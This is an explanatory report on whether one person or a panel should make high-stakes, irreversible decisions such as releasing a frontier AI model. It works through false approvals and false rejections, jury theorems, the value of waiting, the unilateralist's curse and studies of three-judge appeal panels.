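# One decision-maker or a panel for high-stakes, irreversible choices

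## What is being compared, and what makes one decision better than another?

Some decisions can cause serious harm that cannot be undone, such as firing a nuclear weapon, launching a crew into space or approving a drug. Organisations differ over who should have the final say in such cases. Some leave it to one person, who can act quickly and whom everyone can hold responsible. Others give it to a panel, hoping that several people will catch a mistake that one would miss. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) traces the appeal of committees to a reluctance to trust any one person with important questions, and notes that committees take up working hours and cause delay.

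A newer decision of this kind is whether to release a frontier AI model, one of the most capable that exist. A company that releases one cannot know everything people will do with it. If the company also publishes the model's weights, the numbers that let others run the model on their own machines, it cannot get the copies back. Most of the evidence on single decision-makers and panels comes from older fields such as courts, central banks and spaceflight, so applying it to AI takes some care about what is being compared.

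### The arrangements

A single decision-maker is one person who has the final say, whether or not others advise. A panel is several people who decide together under a stated decision rule, which sets how many must agree before the panel acts: any one, a majority, or all. An advisory panel makes recommendations that whoever decides can overrule. Six arrangements built from these parts cover most cases.

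| Arrangement | What it takes to go ahead | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | That person's yes | Only that person |
| One person with an advisory panel | That person's yes, after hearing the panel | Only that person; the panel can object |
| Two people who must both agree | Both say yes | Either of them |
| Majority panel | More than half say yes | Enough members to deny a majority |
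| Unanimous panel | Every member says yes | Any one member |
| One person subject to a later veto | That person's yes, and no veto afterwards | That person before the decision, the veto-holder after it |

Whether two people must both agree or one decides subject to the other's veto, either can stop a project. But if the second person is unsure, absent or slow, the project stalls when both must agree and goes ahead when that person has only a veto.

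The order of review matters too. Sah and Stiglitz compared a committee that requires unanimity with a hierarchy, in which each level examines only what the level below has passed. In their model, the two approve the same projects if they have the same number of reviewers, but the hierarchy can require much less reviewing because it stops reviewing a project after the first refusal.

Few real organisations use any of the six in pure form. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a person he designates decides, and a separate committee can halt a release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). At its rival Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision, but in some cases the board and an independent trust must also approve (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*).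 Comparing one person with a panel therefore mostly means asking what each part of a mixed arrangement contributes.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false approval is going ahead with something that should have been stopped. A false rejection is stopping or delaying something that should have gone ahead. This report uses these plain terms because Sah and Stiglitz call a false rejection a Type I error and a false approval a Type II error, while statisticians who test drugs usually number them the other way round. For a panel of a given size, raising the number of members who must agree reduces false approvals and increases false rejections. How much each changes depends on the voting rule, but every rule involves this tradeoff.

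Counting mistakes is a poor way to choose between decision rules, because approving a bad proposal and rejecting a good one rarely do equal harm. Suppose 95 of 100 proposals are good and would each gain 10, while the other 5 are bad and would each lose 100. A reviewer who approves everything makes only 5 mistakes and earns 950 minus 500, or 450. A stricter reviewer who rejects 4 of the bad proposals but also 20 good ones makes 21 mistakes and earns 750 minus 100, or 650. A reviewer who rejects everything never approves a bad proposal but earns nothing. The better rule is the one with the smaller total loss from both kinds of error, and identifying it requires at least a rough estimate of the harm each kind does.

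False rejections are also much harder to detect than false approvals. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes consulting for a company that made very small loans. The company could learn whether an applicant would repay only if a loan officer had approved the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. An organisation that learns only from its own records will see its false approvals but miss its false rejections, and will probably become more cautious whether or not that improves its decisions.

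The same problem affects AI releases, since a company that withholds a model never observes what the public would have done with it. Withholding can also do harm even when it looks safe. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the release of an AI model that both attackers and defenders could use. Restriction delays only those who have no other way to get a comparable capability. In the paper's baseline, well-resourced attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and the scattered defenders after about 1.43, so withholding the model gives attackers a head start. These figures rest on assumed rates, not measurements, and Commey notes that a head start for attackers does not by itself make release the better policy.

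### Bias and variance

The two errors describe single decisions, while bias and variance describe patterns across many decisions. Bias is error in the same direction across decisions or decision-makers. Variance, also called noise, is scatter among decisions that ought to be alike. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates the difference with teams at a shooting arcade. One team's shots land close together but off to one side of the bull's-eye, which is bias. A noisy team's shots would land all over the target.

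For numerical estimates the two combine exactly. The usual measure of overall error is the mean squared error: take each estimate's distance from the truth, square it, and average the squares. Then

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the true chance that a project fails is 5 percent, and four reviewers estimate it at 4, 6, 10 and 12 percent. Their average is 8, so the bias is 3. Their distances from that average are 4, 2, 2 and 4, so the variance is (16 + 4 + 4 + 16) / 4 = 10. Their errors, measured from the true 5 percent, are −1, 1, 5 and 7, and the average of the squared errors is 76 / 4 = 19. This equals the squared bias, 9, plus the variance, 10.

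Most of the arithmetical case for panels is that averaging removes the error that comes from disagreement among members, but it does not reduce bias. If the four reviewers average their figures and report 8 percent, the squared error falls from 19 to 9, and the remaining 9 is bias. Averaging also doesn't remove correlated errors, which panel members tend to make together, for example because they all read the same report.

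When the decision is a yes or a no, bias pushes decisions towards one of the two errors. A reviewer who always overstates danger, for example, will reject too many proposals. Variance means that the same proposal passes with one reviewer and fails with another. Because of the squaring, mean squared error treats an estimate that is 3 too high the same as one that is 3 too low, even if a false approval causes a loss of 100 and a false rejection a loss of 10. A low mean squared error means the estimates are good, but someone still has to decide how much risk is too much.

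Low variance does not prove that decisions are good, since a panel that rejects everything is perfectly consistent. Disagreement within a panel is not a fault in itself. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that noise is unwanted variability, and that team members with different expertise should not be identical. An organisation should want similar cases to have similar outcomes, and panel members may need to argue a good deal to achieve that.

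### Judging a decision when nobody knows the right answer

Unlike in the examples above, the truth is not given for most high-stakes choices, and waiting for the outcome helps less than one might expect. A proposal with a 95 percent chance of success can fail, and a reckless one can succeed. Luck averages out over hundreds of similar decisions, but a launch or a model release may happen only a few times a year, under different conditions each time.

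People also find it hard to ignore the outcome when they judge a decision. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey with 692 people instead of 20. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who could have a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients die from it. He or his physician chose the operation, and some participants read that it succeeded while others read that it failed. Participants then rated the decision, which was based on the same information in both versions. Those who read of a success rated it higher by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large gap by the standards of psychology. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was 0.64. An inquiry after a disaster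 will have the same trouble, and so will a company reviewing a release that went well.

One part of the problem, the variance in people's judgments, can be measured without knowing the right answer. In what Kahneman calls a noise audit, an organisation gives the same realistic case to several people who do the same job and compares their answers. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters, who judge what risks to cover and at what price, to differ by about 10 percent. They differed by about 55 percent. Whatever the correct figure was, most of the underwriters must have been some way from it.

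The audit can detect scatter but not a bias that everyone shares. It also needs a case that several people can judge separately, so it is of little use for a decision that one chief executive will make once. Kahneman thinks that noise exists in such a choice but that no one can see it, because nobody else is there to disagree. He suggests judging the process by whether the people involved broke the problem into parts, assessed each part independently and on the facts, and held back their overall impression until the end. This is sensible, but a good process is only indirect evidence of a good decision.

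### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

So far a decision has meant yes or no. Often the decision-maker can also wait, and whether waiting is worthwhile depends largely on whether they can reverse a yes.

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, both worked it out. Henry used the example of a ring road around Paris that would run through public forest. Planners used to compare the expected benefit of building with the expected benefit of leaving the land alone, and build if the first was larger. That comparison leaves out what they might gain by waiting. Building now destroys the forest, but if they wait, they may learn what it is worth and can still build later.

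Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in two periods. Let K be the future benefit of keeping the land undeveloped and D the future benefit of developing it, both uncertain today, and let E be the expected value, or probability-weighted average. A planner who waits and then learns the truth can expect E[max(K, D)], since she picks whichever proves larger. A planner who must settle the future choice today can expect only max(E[K], E[D]). The first is never smaller than the second, because choosing after the facts are known is never worse on average than choosing before. The difference is the value of waiting, which economists call option value or quasi-option value. Even someone who is not averse to risk should count it.

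The proposals from earlier will serve again. A project pays +10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05.

- Acting now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.
- Waiting, at a cost of 1, to learn which case holds is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5, because in the bad case the decision-maker simply declines.
- If the loss could be stopped at −5, acting now would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25, and would beat waiting.

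Only the size of the loss has changed, not the odds, and the two options break even when the loss is 20. The delay can be worthwhile without revealing everything. A test that lowers the payoff by 1 and never rejects a good project is worth running if it catches more than one bad project in five. A delay that reveals nothing leaves the decision-maker worse off, with 4.5 − 1 = 3.5.

*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD handbook on cost-benefit analysis, says the value of waiting depends on three conditions holding together: uncertainty, irreversibility, and a chance to learn by waiting. It adds that irreversibility comes in degrees, since a cleared forest may grow back somewhat different. The value of waiting can also be modest. The chapter cites a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, which found that this value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting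 the ordinary valuations right.

AI models fall at different points on this scale. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw access, as Commey notes, but nobody can recall weights that others have copied. Releasing a model through the company's own service is therefore closer to the project with the −5 loss, although any harm done before the withdrawal remains. The company can try to keep the loss small through staged release, opening the model to a few users first and to more as evidence comes in.

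Acting also allows a kind of learning that waiting does not. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) separates learning by doing, which comes from using a technology at larger scale, from learning by waiting, which comes with time alone. Learning by doing risks locking in something dangerous, while learning by waiting delays the gains. Some side effects appear only after enough time has passed, so scaling faster does not always reveal them sooner. In the paper's model, restraint now preserves the option of stopping later.

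But waiting also has dangers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives conditions under which pausing AI development to learn first is the wrong order. Existing hazards continue during the pause, and stronger models may make later safety research more productive. In the arithmetic above, both would raise the loss from waiting above 1, and at 5 waiting would no longer have an advantage.

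All this changes how useful the arrangements in the table are. A later veto is useful while someone can still switch the system off. It is useless once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, so the veto-holder would have to act before the release, which in practice means that she and the other decision-maker must both agree. A panel that requires unanimity but cannot agree has in effect chosen to wait, and whether that was wise depends on whether its members will know more at the next meeting.

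## How do error rates compare for one reviewer, a majority and a unanimous panel?

If each panel member gives a number, such as the chance that a rocket will fail, the panel can average them. If members give only a yes or a no, the panel has to count votes. In both cases, simple probability shows how much a panel improves on one person and when it does worse.

### Averaging estimates

Averaging shrinks the scatter in people's estimates, but correlated errors limit how far. Suppose n people with no bias estimate the same quantity. Each person's errors have variance s², and the errors of any two people have correlation r, which is 0 if one person's error gives no hint of another's and 1 if they always err alike. Then

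variance of the average = s² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r].

The error of the average is the sum of the n individual errors divided by n, and its variance is the average value of its square. The square of the sum contains n² products. In n of these, an error is multiplied by itself, which gives s² on average. In the other n² − n, two different people's errors are multiplied together, which gives r × s² on average. Adding these averages and dividing by n² gives the formula.

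If the errors are independent, r is 0 and five people cut the variance to a fifth of one person's. If r is 0.5, five people cut it only to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, or 60 percent. Adding more people can't cut it below 50 percent, the level two independent people would reach, because 1/n shrinks towards zero but r stays the same.

Most of the gain also comes early. With r at 0.5, a second reviewer cuts the variance to 75 percent of a single reviewer's, a third cuts it to 67 percent, and two more cut it only to 60 percent. Lowering the correlation helps more, since five reviewers with r at 0.2 reach 36 percent, which is lower than a panel of any size can reach with r at 0.5. An organisation that already has three reviewers from the same department would therefore usually gain more by replacing one with an outsider than by adding a fourth from that department.

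In a single case, a shared error looks just like bias. If everyone has read a report that understates a danger, their estimates will all be low and close together. Other reports will overstate other dangers, so over many cases the error counts as variance. That is little help to a panel deciding one case, and its members may take their agreement as a sign that they are right.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

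The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result on majority voting in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. It covers a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. If every member has the same chance of being right, above one half and independent of the others, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100 percent as the group grows, counting only odd sizes to avoid ties.

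If five voters are each right 80 percent of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 20.48 percent, exactly four 40.96 percent, and all five 32.77 percent. The majority is therefore right 94.2 percent of the time. With nine such voters, it is right 98 percent of the time.

The theorem reverses when members are right less than half the time, so a majority is less accurate than a single member. If each of five members is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 31.7 percent of the time, and adding voters lowers that further. A coin flip, at 50 percent, would be more accurate than either the single member or the majority.

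When unsafe items are rare, an organisation can accidentally appoint reviewers who do worse than a coin toss on them. Suppose 5 percent of items are unsafe, and each reviewer approves 99 percent of the safe ones and 60 percent of the unsafe ones. Each reviewer judges about 96 percent of all items correctly, but a majority of three would approve 64.8 percent of the unsafe items, compared with 60 percent for one reviewer. For this reason, a later version of the theorem requires more than overall accuracy. In a criminal trial, for example, each juror must be right more often than not both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent.

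### Three reviewers under three decision rules

We can compare the decision rules using an example with three better reviewers. Each approves an unsafe item with probability 0.2 and blocks a safe one with probability 0.1, and for now we assume their errors are independent. These rates are invented, but the method works for any others.

Under unanimity, an unsafe item gets through only if all three reviewers miss the problem, which happens with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Under majority rule, it gets through if exactly two or all three miss it, with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.008 = 0.104. If one approval is enough, it gets through unless all three block it, with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. The false rejection rates can be calculated in a similar way from each reviewer's 0.1 chance of rejecting a safe item.

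Suppose also that 50 of every 1,000 items are unsafe and that each false rejection counts as a loss of 1. The last two columns give the total loss per 1,000 items when each false approval counts as a loss of 10 and when it counts as a loss of 100.

| Decision rule | Unsafe items approved | Safe items blocked | Loss if a false approval costs 10 | Loss if it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 20% | 10% | 195 | 1,095 |
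| Any one of three may approve | 48.8% | 0.1% | 245 | 2,441 |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 79 | 547 |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 27.1% | 261 | 297 |

The majority makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, so it is better however the two errors are weighted, apart from the extra reviewers' time. Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates false approvals but blocks more than a quarter of the safe items, and it does worse than a single reviewer when a false approval has a weight of only 10.

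Moving from majority rule to unanimity stops 4.8 more unsafe items per 1,000 and blocks about 231 more safe ones. Unanimity is therefore the better rule only if a false approval does more than about 48 times as much harm as a false rejection. This threshold depends on how common unsafe items are. It rises to about 250 if only 1 percent are unsafe and falls to about 10 if 20 percent are. An organisation therefore needs a rough estimate of how many of the proposals it receives are bad before it can decide how strict its panel should be.

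When a false approval is more than about 1,730 times as harmful as a false rejection, blocking every item unread produces a smaller loss than requiring unanimous approval from all three reviewers. For potential harms that large, the panel is worth consulting only if its members become better at spotting unsafe items.

### When reviewers share evidence

Reviewers who work on the same case are unlikely to make fully independent errors. Suppose that in a quarter of cases all three rely on one source, such as a single test report, and vote the same way. If the source misleads them as often as a lone reviewer errs, they approve 20 percent of the unsafe items in those cases. In the other cases they judge independently. A panel that must be unanimous to approve an item then approves 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 5.6 percent of unsafe items, seven times the 0.8 percent it would approve if all errors were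 independent.

Majority rule is less affected, with false approvals rising from 10.4 to 12.8 percent. The break-even stays at 48 because both rules give the same result in the shared cases. But unanimity now has a smaller advantage. If a false approval counts as a loss of 100, unanimity's total loss rises from 297 to 497, and the majority's from 547 to 684.

Adding reviewers doesn't solve this. A unanimous panel of five would still approve 5.0 percent of unsafe items, barely fewer than a panel of three, and would block 33 percent of safe items, compared with 23 percent for three. The example also assumes that the shared report has only a mild effect. If the report made every unsafe item look safe, a unanimous panel of three would approve 25.6 percent of them.

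An organisation can estimate how much reviewers' errors overlap from items it already knows to be unsafe. If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of such items and their errors are independent, both will miss the same item 4 percent of the time. If they instead share a single judgement in a quarter of cases and are independent in the rest, both will miss it 8 percent of the time. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.25 in the variance formula.

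Reviewers can make the same errors even if they never meet. Secret ballots stop people from copying one another, but votes are still correlated when they have common causes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. These causes include shared evidence, a shared method, a shared professional vocabulary and even the heat in the room. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, just before the financial crisis, who held similar theories about the economy and looked at the same apparently safe bank balance sheets. A larger panel from the same profession would probably have given the same reassurance.

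*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* applies this point to courts and expert panels. Jurors vote on their interpretation of shared evidence, whereas Condorcet's model in effect treats each vote as a separate observation of the truth. Adding jurors can make the interpretation more reliable, but it cannot help if the evidence itself is misleading.

The theorem requires reviewers to be both independent and competent, and steps that make one of these assumptions more plausible usually make the other less so. For example, grouping cases by the kind of evidence the reviewers saw would make their remaining errors independent within each group. But in some groups the evidence is misleading, and each reviewer is wrong more often than right.

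A more believable result follows from the weaker assumption that members need not be competent in every case, but high competence is more common than equally low competence. Suppose each member is right 80 percent of the time in nine cases out of ten, but only 20 percent of the time in the tenth, misleading case. One person is then right 74 percent of the time overall, and a majority of five is right 85 percent of the time. No majority panel does better than 90 percent, however large, because a large panel gets almost every misleading case wrong. Dietrich concludes more generally that larger groups do better, but even huge ones remain fallible.

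### Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies

Organisations rarely collect all the votes at once, and Sah and Stiglitz studied how the arrangement of reviewers affects both errors and workload. In a committee, every member reviews every project. In a hierarchy, a project moves up to the next level only if the current level approves it. In a polyarchy, the organisation accepts a project as soon as any one reviewer approves it. An author who sends a manuscript to one publisher after another faces a polyarchy.

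Their earlier *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) compares hierarchy and polyarchy. With two of the reviewers from the example, a hierarchy approves 4 percent of unsafe items and blocks 19 percent of safe ones, while a polyarchy approves 36 percent and blocks 1 percent. The reviewers are equally skilled in both, so the difference comes entirely from the structure.

The workload also differs. With three reviewers, a committee needs three reviews per item, and a three-level hierarchy needs 2.6 on average. The hierarchy saves little because most items are safe and go through all three levels. If 95 percent of the items were unsafe, it would need only 1.3. A polyarchy needs about 1.2 reviews per item in the original example because the first reviewer approves most items, which then need no further review.

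The 1988 paper also analyzes how many committee members should have to agree. Majority rule is best if reviewers are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, and approving a random project without review would break even on average. A stricter rule is better if the projects are worse or reviewers are more likely to approve bad ones.

In the example, the odds that an item is safe start at 19 to 1. A reviewer approves 90 percent of safe items and 20 percent of unsafe ones, so each approval multiplies those odds by 4.5. A reviewer blocks 10 percent of safe items and 80 percent of unsafe ones, so each objection divides them by 8. After two approvals and one objection, the odds are 19 × 4.5 × 4.5 / 8, or about 48 to 1. Approving such an item is worthwhile on average only if a false approval is less than 48 times as bad as a false rejection. That ratio is also the break-even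 point between majority rule and unanimity.

The same calculation works for larger panels. In a panel of five, the odds that an item is safe are about 974 to 1 with one objection and about 27 to 1 with two. If a false approval causes a loss of 100, the best rule for this panel is therefore to require four approvals. That rule's total loss per 1,000 items is about 111, compared with 297 for three reviewers who must all agree. Sah and Stiglitz prove that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the number required should rise by less than the number of members. An organisation that enlarges a unanimous panel and keeps the unanimity rule will usually make it too strict.

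Their model lets members tell one another only yes or no, so a reviewer with a faint worry and one with proof of a fatal flaw each cast one vote. They considered this a realistic picture of large organisations because they thought it difficult or impossible for people to share everything they know. A small panel with an afternoon to talk can do better, but only if its members bring up what they know.

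### Voting with the decision rule in mind

The error rates above also assume that each reviewer votes on his or her own findings, whatever the decision rule. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argued in *Convicting the Innocent* that careful jurors would not vote this way. Conviction corresponds to approval because it needs everyone's agreement, so a wrongful conviction is a false approval. The usual defence of unanimity is that it makes wrongful convictions rarer, although it also lets more guilty people go, as in the table.

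A juror who wants the right verdict should consider when her vote would change it. Under unanimity, her vote to acquit matters only if every other juror has voted to convict, in which case they probably all saw signs of guilt. Even if she saw signs of innocence, the combined evidence may point to guilt, so she has a reason to vote against her own impression.

Suppose three reviewers judge the same item, approval must be unanimous, and one reviewer finds a fault. Her objection matters only if the other two approve, and in that case the odds are 48 to 1 that the item is safe. She should still object if approving an unsafe item is 100 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, but she should approve if it is only 10 times as bad.

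The others can reason in the same way, and if everyone always approved, their approvals would carry no information. In the stable outcome, no reviewer could do better by changing how she votes. If a false approval counts as a loss of 10, a reviewer who finds a fault then approves anyway about 32 percent of the time. The unanimous panel's false approvals rise from 0.8 to 9.4 percent, while its false rejections fall only from 27 to 19 percent. With the same losses, reviewers on a majority panel have no reason to vote strategically. The majority panel's false approval rate is slightly higher, at 10.4 percent, but its false rejection rate is only 2.8 percent.

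A larger panel makes the problem worse. With twelve reviewers, each one who finds a fault has to assume that the other eleven found none, so she approves about 83 percent of the time. The panel then approves 16.9 percent of unsafe items, more than the panel of three. If everyone voted on their own findings, the panel would approve almost none. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found the same pattern in their jury model, where unanimity can make both kinds of error likely and a larger jury can convict more innocent people.

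The argument against unanimity applies only where that rule is stricter than the relative harm of the two errors justifies. With three reviewers, unanimity is the right rule once a false approval is more than 48 times as bad as a false rejection, and no reviewer then has a reason to hide an objection. With twelve, the threshold is about 36 million times. The argument is therefore much stronger against large unanimous juries than against requiring two or three people to agree on something very dangerous.

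Real people may not reason this way. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the prediction in the laboratory. Contrary to the theory, its juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. A model in which people tend towards the better choice but sometimes make mistakes could explain both the individual votes and the group verdicts. Such mistakes may help explain why unanimity protected innocent defendants better, since one mistaken vote to acquit is enough to prevent a conviction.

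Coughlan notes in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* that actual juries also differ from the model because jurors can talk to each other and a split jury can lead to a mistrial. When a split jury leads to a mistrial, acquittal also requires unanimity. A juror's vote to acquit can then matter when everyone else wants to acquit too, so she can no longer assume that the others saw signs of guilt.

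Reviewers who talk before voting don't have to guess what the others found. Suppose the three reviewers honestly share their findings, which are one fault and two clean checks. If the loss from a false approval is 10, all three will agree to approve, whether the panel requires a majority or unanimity. If the loss is 100, all three will agree to block. The decision rule matters much less when people with the same aims share what they found, and more when their aims differ or one member can talk the others out of a sound objection.

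The theory and evidence give little reason to fear that a small unanimous panel will approve something dangerous because its members vote strategically. The more certain drawback of unanimity is that it blocks safe items.

### When any one person may act

The loosest rule, under which any one person's approval is enough, often arises without anybody choosing it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide the risks outweigh the benefits, but one disagrees and goes ahead, and the temperature falls for everybody.

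They call the resulting tendency the unilateralist's curse. In their model, N people each estimate the true value V of some action, and each acts if the estimate is positive. An estimate equals V plus an independent random error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x, one person holds back from a harmful action with probability F(−V). The probability that somebody acts is therefore

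1 − F(−V)^N.

If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value of the action is −1, one person alone would act wrongly 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is about 50 percent, and with twenty it is 97 percent.

Each person in the model wants what is best for everyone and is as likely to guess too low as too high. The group still goes wrong because its most optimistic member decides for everyone. Economists call a similar effect the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues describe their result as the reverse side of Condorcet's theorem. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth while its highest estimate moves further above it.

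For example, the wealthy grazier Thomas Austin brought a few rabbits from England to Australia in 1859 so he could hunt them. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse also works in reverse. When any member can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides for the group, and good proposals fail too often. This is why the unanimous panel in the three-reviewer example blocks 27.1 percent of the safe items. The United Nations Security Council gives each of its five permanent members a veto. National interests explain some vetoes, but others may reflect honest disagreement about what would be best for everyone.

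The paper proposes a principle of conformity as the remedy. Under this principle, someone who could act or block alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the effect. The paper describes three ways to follow it.

- **Share information before deciding.** People who know the same facts disagree less. But some disagreement usually remains, and the people involved may not know who else is in their position. Sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous act, as with a recipe for a biological weapon.
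- **Raise the bar for acting.** Each person asks what the action is probably worth, assuming that his or her estimate is the highest of all. Suppose the true values of possible actions average zero, with a standard deviation of 1, like the errors. A person alone should act on any positive estimate. With two people, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only above 1. This requires no communication, but few people can do the calculation, and it requires a guess at how many others there are.
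- **Defer to the group in action.** People keep their own opinions but let an institution, a vote or a chosen person decide.

In a simulation with five people, Bostrom and colleagues found that letting the tallest person decide worked almost as well as raising everyone's bar for acting. Height has nothing to do with judgment, but the rule works because a person picked for height is no more optimistic than anyone else. In the three-reviewer example, picking one reviewer in advance cuts false approvals from 48.8 to 20 percent. A majority vote cuts them to 10.4 percent, and in the simulation a vote came close to the best possible result.

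If several people could each take a dangerous step on their own, giving any one of them the sole right to decide is much better than leaving the decision to whoever is keenest to act. A vote is better still, provided everyone accepts the result.

In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Such agreements are harder to reach between countries. If each nation follows only its own laws, the most permissive nation decides for all of them.

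A vote also requires deciding who takes part. Including only those able to act can skew the result toward action, because people who thought the idea was bad may never have developed the ability. People the action would affect also have a claim to a vote. If four nations agree to accept the result but a fifth says it will go ahead regardless, the four have some reason to exclude the fifth.

The most serious objection to the principle is that much progress began with people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access presumably opposed a leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They add that where other pressures, such as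 deference to the Church, already held people back too much, the curse may have done some good by pushing the other way. This last reply is a major concession, because it means the principle helps only where people are not already too cautious. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to the paper, adds that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

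In the three-reviewer example, letting any one reviewer approve is the best of the three panel rules as long as a false approval is less than about 1.3 times as bad as a false rejection. That may well be true of publishing a mistaken theory, since others can refute it later, but it isn't true of releasing rabbits on a continent where nobody can get rid of them.

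## What happens when appeal judges sit in threes?

The calculations so far gave each reviewer a fixed chance of being wrong, but on a real panel a member's vote may also depend on who the other members are. Most organisations can't measure this, because whoever picks the panel usually does so with the case in mind. The US federal courts of appeals come closer to an experiment because they choose panels largely by chance. They decide tens of thousands of cases a year, mostly in panels of three judges under majority rule.

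### How a case gets its three judges

A federal trial judge normally decides a case alone. The losing side can usually appeal to one of twelve regional courts, known as circuits. Federal law requires three judges on a panel and lets each court decide how to select them. The full court can rehear a case that a panel has decided, but it rarely does. The circuit's decision is final in nearly all cases, since the Supreme Court hears only 70 to 80 a year.

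Researchers need cases to be assigned at random to separate the effect of the judges from the effect of the cases. If a clerk sent the weakest discrimination claims to conservative judges, those judges would reject more claims even if they were no stricter than their colleagues. With random assignment, every kind of panel gets the same mix of strong and weak cases on average, so a persistent difference in results must come from the judges. Most studies sort judges by the party of the president who appointed them, so "Republican appointee" and "Democratic appointee" are only rough guides to a judge's views.

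Federal appeals judges are assigned to panels less randomly than scholars long assumed. Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, collected data on more than 10,000 panels that sat between September 2008 and August 2013. They had a computer draw panels from the same judges 100,000 times and compared the number of Republican appointees on the simulated and real panels. In four of the twelve circuits, the real panels differed from the simulated ones by more than chance would readily explain. The Ninth Circuit, for example, had 505 panels of only Democratic appointees, compared with an average of 442 in the simulations.

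This result depends partly on what counts as a panel. When Chilton and Levy counted repeat sittings by the same three judges within a week as one panel, only two circuits still stood out, and the departures across all twelve were no larger than chance could produce. They prefer the original count because letting some trios sit more often than others is itself a departure from chance.

They saw no sign that anyone was steering cases. Courts have to work around holidays, illness and the preferences of semi-retired judges, and they avoid giving one judge several busy weeks in a row. Levy (2017) interviewed 35 judges and senior administrators in five circuits for *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* and argued that courts can have valid reasons to depart from random assignment.

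When measuring influence, how cases are assigned to panels matters more than how the panels are formed. Chilton and Levy treat the two as separate questions. Cohen and Dehejia (2024), in *Judges Judging Judges*, tested case assignment and found that it appeared random. Too many one-party panels would therefore change how often a litigant faces one, but probably not the estimate of how such a panel behaves.

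### How a judge's vote changes with her colleagues

In *Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit*, Revesz (1997) studied the Washington court that hears most challenges to federal environmental rules. He found that the ideology of a judge's colleagues predicted her vote better than her own ideology did. When an industry challenged a rule, Republican-majority panels ruled against the agency more than half the time, compared with less than 15 percent for Democratic-majority panels.

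Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, looked for the same pattern across the country. They gathered 4,958 published decisions, with 14,874 votes, in areas of law where they expected judges to disagree along party lines. They labelled each vote liberal or conservative. For example, a vote for a woman suing over sex discrimination counted as liberal, as did a vote to uphold an environmental rule against an industry challenge. Overall, Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51 percent of the time and Republican appointees 38 percent.

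The table shows how often each group voted liberally with different colleagues, leaving out the areas where the two groups barely differed.

| Judge | With two Republican appointees | With one of each | With two Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican appointee | 30% | 35% | 44% |
| Democratic appointee | 45% | 51% | 63% |

Replacing both colleagues raises a Republican appointee's rate by 14 points and a Democratic appointee's by 18. Replacing the judge instead changes the rate by 15 to 19 points, so colleagues matter about as much as the judge's own party. A Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees votes almost exactly like a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican ones.

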